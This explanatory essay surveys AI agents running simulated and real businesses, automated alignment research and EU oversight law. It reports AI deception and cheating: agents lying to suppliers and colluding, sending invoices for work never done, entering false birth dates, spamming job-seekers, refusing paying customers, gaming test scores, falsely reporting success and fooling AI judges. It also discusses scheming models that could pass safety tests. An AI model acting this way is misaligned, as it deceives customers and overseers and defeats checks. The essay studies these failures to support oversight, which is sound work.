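*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts language-model agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for 500 simulated days. Its score is its final cash balance. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

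The agent can use 34 tools any number of times each simulated week. It can set prices, aim advertising at particular customers, pay for development and server capacity, negotiate with large clients, and buy market research. It does this by writing programs, which can also search a database of orders, payments and support tickets. At the start of each week, the software clears the agent's history, except for a memory file that the agent writes.

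NovaMind's customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and tastes. A customer subscribes if the product seems good enough for its price, and can cancel on a later billing date if it no longer does. The agent never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

Mistakes take a while to show. The simulator updates each customer's satisfaction, S, every day:

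S today = k × S yesterday + (1 − k) × (perceived quality − quality expected at that price)

The constant k determines how slowly customers change their minds. Suppose k is 0.9 and a customer has long been getting 10 points more quality than expected. If overloaded servers suddenly drop quality to 10 points below expectations, the customer's satisfaction doesn't turn negative until the seventh day. The customer may not cancel until the next billing date, perhaps weeks later. Cancellations then damage the company's reputation, so fewer new customers sign up, including from related groups.

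A fall in new customers can also have many causes, because the simulator multiplies several factors together:

expected new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the company's posts × demand surges × (prospects from advertising + referrals)

If reputation drops by 10% and the economic factor by 20%, the expected number of prospects falls from 100 a day to 72. A crowded market could produce the same fall. The daily number also varies at random, with a standard deviation of about 10 when the average is 100, so a single bad day means little. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations, and the competitor catches up faster when NovaMind improves its product for everyone than when NovaMind improves it for one group.

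Chen and colleagues ran each of ten models three times.

| Manager | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | $27.8 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $21.3 million |
| Fixed rules, without a language model | – | $15.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $0.39 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | $0.10 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | $0.07 million |
| Five other models | 3 each | 0 |

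Only two models finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and neither made a profit in every run. The best runs make the models look better than they are. An investor who had relied on GPT-5.5 for a single run would probably have lost everything. All the runs used the same random seed, so the results may be partly specific to one version of the market.

The fixed rules kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted server capacity to recent use. They beat eight of the ten models. But the researchers had tried many settings for these rules in the simulator and reported the best, and no real manager can rerun a company to find the best settings. Even the best model fell far short of the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues loosely estimate was possible.

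The stronger models were better at inferring what they couldn't see. They spent more of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each group, whereas most models did worse than random choice. In the early weeks, they also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead more accurately. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation of future renewals, and GPT-5.5 searched old negotiations for signs of what large clients would accept.

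Final cash is a very incomplete measure of the state of a business. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through and switched to cutting costs and collecting what money it could. GPT-5.5 kept a steady customer base throughout. A buyer would presumably pay more for GPT-5.5's company, by much more than the $6 million difference in cash.

### A lender that has to survive eleven years

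*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) tested a narrower job in a simulator called EnterpriseArena. The agent is the finance chief of a consumer lending company with $15 million in cash, and has to keep it solvent for 132 months. Each month it must choose whether to close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. Money takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waits until cash is short may run out first.

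Han and colleagues report that only 16% of runs survived, although the survival rates they list for the eleven models average 19%. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the most successful model, surviving in 80% of its runs, compared with 20% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model kept making forecasts but never closed the books, so its forecasts were based on poor information.

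GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and went bankrupt every time, after an average of 43 months. Before that, its cash peaked at an average of $38.9 million, more than double its starting amount, so a board reviewing its performance at that point would have considered it an excellent finance chief.

Two finance professionals also ran the company, and both survived.

| | Finance professionals | Qwen3.5-9B |
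|---|---|---|
| Survival | 100% | 80% |
| Average score | $152.2 million | $78.8 million |
| Money raised | $207.1 million | $92.4 million |
| Months spent closing the books | 94% | 28% |
| Months spent trying to raise money | 3% | 14% |

The professionals spent nearly all their turns getting better feedback, and raised money before the downturn. That is a sensible way to manage when information is hard to get. But there were only two of them, and their years of experience match those of the two experts who checked the simulator's finances. If they were the same people, they may have known that a downturn was coming. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

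### A vending machine with daily sales

Feedback is quicker in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, from a company that studies AI agents by letting them run businesses. An agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales come in every day and depend on things like price, weather and season. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. These were the top ten in late September 2026:

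| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 |

Claude Opus 4.7 comes well ahead of GPT-5.5 at running a vending business, but at NovaMind it kept cutting costs after setbacks and finished with less than half its starting money, while GPT-5.5's best run made more than $20 million. Chen and colleagues suggest that such differences arise partly because a vending business can build up profits fairly steadily, whereas NovaMind has to make large investments that pay off much later.

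According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. But the agents are told that only the bank balance counts, so money saved by lying to a supplier counts as much as money saved by careful shopping. Chen and colleagues add that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists collusion and lying among the problems that Andon Labs found when its agents ran real businesses. Profit from such conduct would appear in a company's accounts long before the effects of any lawsuit or loss of trust.

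Few human results are available for comparison. Several models of the time easily beat the human baseline of $844 that IntuitionLabs gives for the original Vending-Bench. The second version has different rules, so that figure can't be compared directly with the balances above.

### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Real customers have been much harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026, three leading models each thought up and ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money.

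In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents couldn't approach strangers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
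|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule very strictly. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". All three models lost money, so an agent that never opened a business would have beaten them.

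The ranking is also statistically weak. The gap between Astra's average loss and Fable's is $113, with a standard error of about $88, so luck could easily explain it. Half of Fable's losses came from one business, which sold funeral programmes.

Seventy-seven hours is long enough to learn some things. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its 11 sales imply roughly 650 clicks, from which a typical business would have made about 26 sales. That shortfall is too large to explain by luck, although a new website may be at a disadvantage against an established one. Fable also spent about $156 per sale and took in about $63, but some of that spending was probably one-time setup costs.

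The agents' conduct was also visible quickly. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on forms, while Fable refused to give a false one. Gemini 4 Neon also promised customers things it didn't yet have.

A test this short can't show whether customers will come back. Fable sold energy-code reports to builders, and a builder who needs one report may well need another next month. If so, some of the advertising counted as a loss in the test was an investment in later sales. Demand may also have been unusual in early December, particularly for Santa Picked Up, a Christmas-themed business.

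Rewarding growth would discourage inaction, but over such a short window revenue is a poor proxy for a company's value, because an agent can raise it by spending on advertising. EnterpriseArena values a company at five times its revenue over the past year, plus its cash, minus a charge for using tools. Fable's five businesses took in $698 in 77 hours. At that rate they would take in about $79,000 in a year, and five times that is nearly $400,000, even though they were losing money on every sale.

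### Other agents with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer restrictions. Seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None made any revenue. Almost all chose to stay idle for most of the time, one for over 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and bombarded them with messages.

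Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it had not done. The seven agents' invoices came to $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them. If the score had counted invoices sent instead of money received, this would have looked like the most successful business by far. The agents also used about $2,800 of computing, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on transactions. Andon Labs left computing out of its loss figures, so the losses in MMM-Bench were larger than reported.

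Starting with an existing business didn't help much in an earlier test, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The agent took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours with a $350 budget. It improved the software, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

Andon Labs has also run real shops and vending machines for longer periods. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked one vending machine's agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same article's headline describes Andon Labs' San Francisco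 shop, in September 2026, as having no customers and losing money fast.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm made a much better first impression. The company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority to run it, and after two weeks PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a success. But a café run by an AI is a novelty, and two weeks of sales can't show whether customers came once out of curiosity or will become regulars.

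### Why simulated profits haven't carried over

The best agent in Vending-Bench 2 multiplied its money by 31 in a simulated year, while agents with real money have mostly lost it. Quick and reliable feedback could explain part of the difference. The simulated vending machine produces sales every day under rules that don't change, so an agent can raise a price on Monday and see the effect within a week. The owner of a new website with one sale in three days can learn almost nothing from that result.

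But the simulations differ from real business in other ways that could matter just as much.

- Time: the vending agents had a year to make a profit, and those in MMM-Bench had just over three days. Few human founders would have made a profit that quickly either, and nobody gave a group of people the same money and the same 77 hours.
- Finding customers: a vending machine on a simulated street has passers-by. In MMM-Bench, all 12 sales came through Google advertisements that the agents had to pay for.
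- Manipulation: real people have a reason to trick an agent, and can try anything they think of.
- Permission: some websites require a human to accept their terms. Astra refused to do so on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help.
- General ability: Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and that is a problem even where feedback is good.

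When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, so the long horizon isn't the models' only difficulty. But a short run also leaves less time for investments to pay off, so it doesn't show how the models would do if feedback simply came sooner. Removing the competitor made the task much easier, which suggests that a changing market is a large part of the problem. Models also did worse inside Claude Code or Codex, two programs designed for software engineering, because they took far fewer actions. Some of what looks like bad judgement may therefore come from the software around the model.

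None of these experiments changed the delay alone. Researchers could do that by running NovaMind twice with the same customers and competitor. One group of agents would see each customer's satisfaction every day, and the other would have to infer it from cancellations. If the first group earned far more, poor feedback would be holding the models back. If both groups went bankrupt at the same rate, better feedback alone would do little to help an AI manager.

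## AI alignment research, where a mistake may surface too late

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers who wrongly conclude that a very capable system is safe may discover their mistake only when the system does something nobody can undo. By contrast, when an AI agent bankrupts a small company, the failure is obvious and the owners can start another.

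AI companies may hand much of this research to AI agents anyway. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith gives speed as the main reason. If AI accelerates the work of making AI more capable while safety work still depends on a few people, those people will probably run out of time.

### The plan and its final judgement

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe the plan as a chain of handovers.

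1. People build Agent 0, which can write code and run experiments, and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to make its successor, Agent 1, safe.
3. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
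4. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the work on Agent 2. People hand over more of the research each time.

The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, because small risks add up. If each handover carries an independent 2% risk that the new agent is scheming, the chance of at least one scheming agent in ten handovers is about 18%, even if every estimate is correct.

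Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden goals could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. An early agent could scheme and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make the next agent safe, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

Feedback on such an assessment has most of the defects seen in earlier cases. If the company judges a model dangerous and holds it back, it never learns how the model would have behaved, just as a court that jails a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. If the company deploys the model and it behaves well, the model may be safe or may be waiting for a better opportunity to do harm, so only a disaster would give unmistakable feedback.

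### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria of success, but some are easy to supervise. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. Other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a laboratory experiment implies about a future model's behaviour, are hard to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

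Tasks that seem well defined also involve such judgement calls. An agent told to search a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to invent, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Each choice affects the value of the final result.

Scientists have often misjudged fuzzy questions and later corrected themselves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake lasted for decades but harmed nobody. Alignment researchers can also correct many of their smaller mistakes as new evidence comes in, but they can't test an overall safety assessment by releasing a dangerous model to see what happens.

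*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, testing a new drug on patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

People who make AI more capable face a less severe version of this trade-off. They can train a trading system with pretend money, then with real money, and accept some losses. According to the note, the direct test in alignment may be catastrophic, and the safe tests may measure the wrong thing.

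### Why human approval is a poor teacher

If there are no outcomes to train on, developers could train research agents on human approval. Reviewers would rate the agents' papers, and training would make highly rated work more common. When a task is hard to supervise, this teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain an obvious error and another 100 a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they approve 900 papers, of which 100 (11%) are wrong. Training then removes half of the obvious errors and turns the other half into subtle ones. Reviewers now approve 985 papers, of which 135 (14%) are wrong. Training has raised the approval rate from 90% to 98.5% while making approved papers less reliable.

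Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why errors may be harder for reviewers to spot in AI-written research than in human research. An agent can make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them carefully. Eventually, their arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

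Current models already produce misleading work on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues have not measured whether AI-written research contains more hidden errors than human research, and a simple count would miss those hidden errors. They suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by AI agents, tries to find them.

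### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also go wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose the odds that a new agent is safe start at 1 to 1, and ten papers each report a different test. A safe agent passes every test and a scheming one passes each test half the time, so each pass doubles the odds of safety.

If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. Ten passes therefore multiply the odds that the agent is not scheming by 1,024 and reduce the risk of scheming to about 0.1%. But the tests may all rest on one assumption, such as a particular theory of why language models behave as they do, so that an agent that can fool one test can fool them all. In that case, a scheming agent passes all ten half the time, so ten passes only double the odds and the risk is still 33%.

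Most real collections of evidence fall somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a shared flaw makes every test useless, so that a scheming agent is certain to pass. If the tests are otherwise independent, then:

P(a scheming agent passes all n tests) = q + (1 − q) × (½)ⁿ

With q at 10%, ten passes multiply the odds by about 10, which leaves a risk of roughly 9%. A thousand more papers of the same kind would hardly lower that risk, because the multiplier cannot exceed 1/q, which is 10 here. Researchers would learn more from checking the assumption, or from one test that doesn't depend on it.

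Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique. Others may come from the agents' shared training or from biases that human reviewers share. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

Experiments in which AI models mark answers show how strongly their errors can be linked. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's combined error, which implies that K judges are worth

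K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in panels built from one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 in panels built from another. At 0.7, ten judges are worth about 1.4. Mixing models didn't help much in *SLMJury*, where the best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. Marking answers is a much simpler job than assessing safety, but these results count against relying on a large panel of AI reviewers to catch an AI researcher's mistakes.

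An agent could reduce the problem by basing the assessment on a few key papers, but then people would have to trust its choice of papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The accuracy of its predictions would be used to score the new studies as a summary.

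### A weak teacher and a strong student

Agents have already automated some alignment research on problems where a computer can score the result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This resembles the problem people face when they have to supervise an AI more capable than they are.

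The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student would score 80% after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's help has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

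The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, and the score of 0.97 may overstate how well those methods work. The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise, though they suspect they applied the method badly.

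The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. On the coding problems, agents ran programs they were supposed to judge without running. The researchers could recognise these tricks because they knew what a legitimate solution looked like, but the agents found new ones after each repair to the test.

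### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Anthropic's larger study, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, each with three to five public tests. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each training run took about 30 minutes, and the work lasted up to 48 hours.

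The score is the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that a method covers:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined the tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the headroom on one test and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

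| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
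| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the agents' leading methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

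For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is uneven because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was typically the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents were also much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each to run (not counting the training hardware), compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

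The study's check on side effects was weak. It disqualified a method only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. It also used so few questions that it could miss a fall of less than about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The agents' ideas were also very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which dominates the literature. This did no harm when a test could reject bad methods, but a similar lack of variety would matter more in research where nobody can run such a test.

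Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan, but none of those attempts reached the top three.

In a trial closer to the plan for handovers, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

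### Why these tasks were checkable

In both studies, someone had already chosen a number to measure success. Each attempt took minutes or hours, a separate program scored it, and a bad result on a small model did no harm. Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable". In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) uses Carlsmith's phrase "number-go-up tasks" and points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. They also have to judge whether a safety technique will keep working as models get smarter.

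The numbers are surrogates for safety, as extra heartbeats were for survival in the heart drug trial. A model that tells fewer lies in a test may not be safer in untested situations. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also conducted and judged the behavioural audits, while another Claude model had devised the training. If Claude models tend to overlook the same kind of bad behaviour, the audits could miss what the training missed.

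### Transfer from checkable tasks

One way to prepare agents for uncheckable work is to train them on similar work that people can check, then rely on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use that skill to design a new experiment that shows whether a model is honest.

Carlsmith suggests testing this kind of transfer in steps. If people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that the model will also do well at level 3. They would be weaker evidence if the model is scheming, because it could behave well at every level people can check and differently at levels they can't.

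Bowkis and colleagues object that the last step can't be measured. An agent may learn to predict the results of honesty tests very well, but if the tests don't capture honesty, that skill is of little use for the real task. A surrogate index has the same weakness. Researchers could eventually check the job-training programme's index against real results, but for a safety assessment that check may come too late.

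Language models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, doesn't answer the objection, because readers can usually tell good writing from bad, so models have had fairly reliable feedback on it. Researchers could get better evidence by giving a model the notes from halfway through a recently finished research project it has not seen, then comparing its judgement with the project's eventual findings.

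### Debate and decomposition

Another approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In decomposition, people or AI systems split a hard question into easier ones, answer those and combine the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, or one criticises the other's work, and a less capable judge decides who is right. Debate is meant to help because a flaw should be easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out.

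Debate between AIs helped people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The human experiments had 507 participants in total. In the basic version, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI arguing for one answer made no significant difference.

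The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would score 50%. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model of each pair as judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that did not improve, the judge mostly took the criticism on trust. Nearly all of the benefit came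 from a single critique, and longer arguments added little.

That explanation is hard to apply to a safety assessment. Researchers checked whether the critic was better than the judge by comparing both with known answers, and they had not tested subjects with less clear-cut answers.

Debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

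| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

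But the critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

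*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines debate with decomposition. The AI systems cooperate rather than compete, reducing their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such methods are ready for safety assessments. An assessment might require deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Decomposition still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but nobody has shown that this is true in alignment research.

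Combining the answers is another obstacle. Unlike the steps of a logical proof, the parts of a safety assessment can all be correct and still lead to a wrong conclusion, because they are probabilities that may share hidden assumptions. People could correctly judge that each of the ten papers doubles the odds, and still multiply the odds by 1,024 when they should have doubled them. In the debate experiments, judges settled separate questions with known answers, so the experiments didn't test combining them.

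### Automating the checkable part first

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Some research aims to improve a single number. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where people may disagree about what a result means but can run another experiment to find out. Mathematics is also easier to evaluate because people can reliably check a proof. Conceptual research, such as describing threats that don't exist yet, is the hardest to evaluate because people can only think and argue about it.

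Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to help with the conceptual work. Thousands of automated researchers could test oversight methods on questions with known answers. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training and see whether physicists from other fields could reach the same results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and look for methods that help people find them. The methods that worked best would then help people evaluate conceptual research on alignment.

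Carlsmith's first target is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Its work should be easier for people to check than superhuman research. Companies have a commercial reason to solve part of the evaluation problem, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate, such as devising business strategies.

The argument depends on how much conceptual research people need before they can build that first AI. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building it requires no major conceptual advance, but accepts that assembling the evidence for its safety is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues see more danger in that step, because the experiments contain many small judgement calls and the assessment has to combine them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, adds that experimental research, conceptual research and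 the direct work of making a particular system more aligned differ in how much damage a subtly misaligned agent could do.

Experience with weaker models will be more useful if each new model differs only slightly from the last, because a sudden jump in ability could make methods that worked on one generation fail on the next. Progress also depends on how quickly ideas can be tested. The agents in Anthropic's August study could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some more serious failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so each test will take much longer and alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Carlsmith worries that there may be too little time for the research even if the agents can do it well, and considers it extremely important for developers to be able to slow down work on more capable systems.

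## Laws that require a person to oversee automated decisions

When an automated decision affects a particular person, such as a loan applicant, lawmakers have mostly relied on requiring a human to take part, a simpler safeguard than debate between AI systems.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design risky systems so that people can oversee them.

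### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

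The word "solely" seems easy to get around, because a bank could have a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that lenders made the decisions.

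The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

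A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person at the end of the process. But the court gave no percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores presumably meets the test, while one that refuses 60 might not. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because the bank's staff may be following the score without thinking, or may have examined each application and agreed. Repayment records can't fully show which, since applicants who don't get a loan have no chance to repay it.

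The UK inherited the GDPR but has since replaced Article 22 of its version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to *Automated individual decision-making*.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a system's provider to make it possible for overseers to:

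- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

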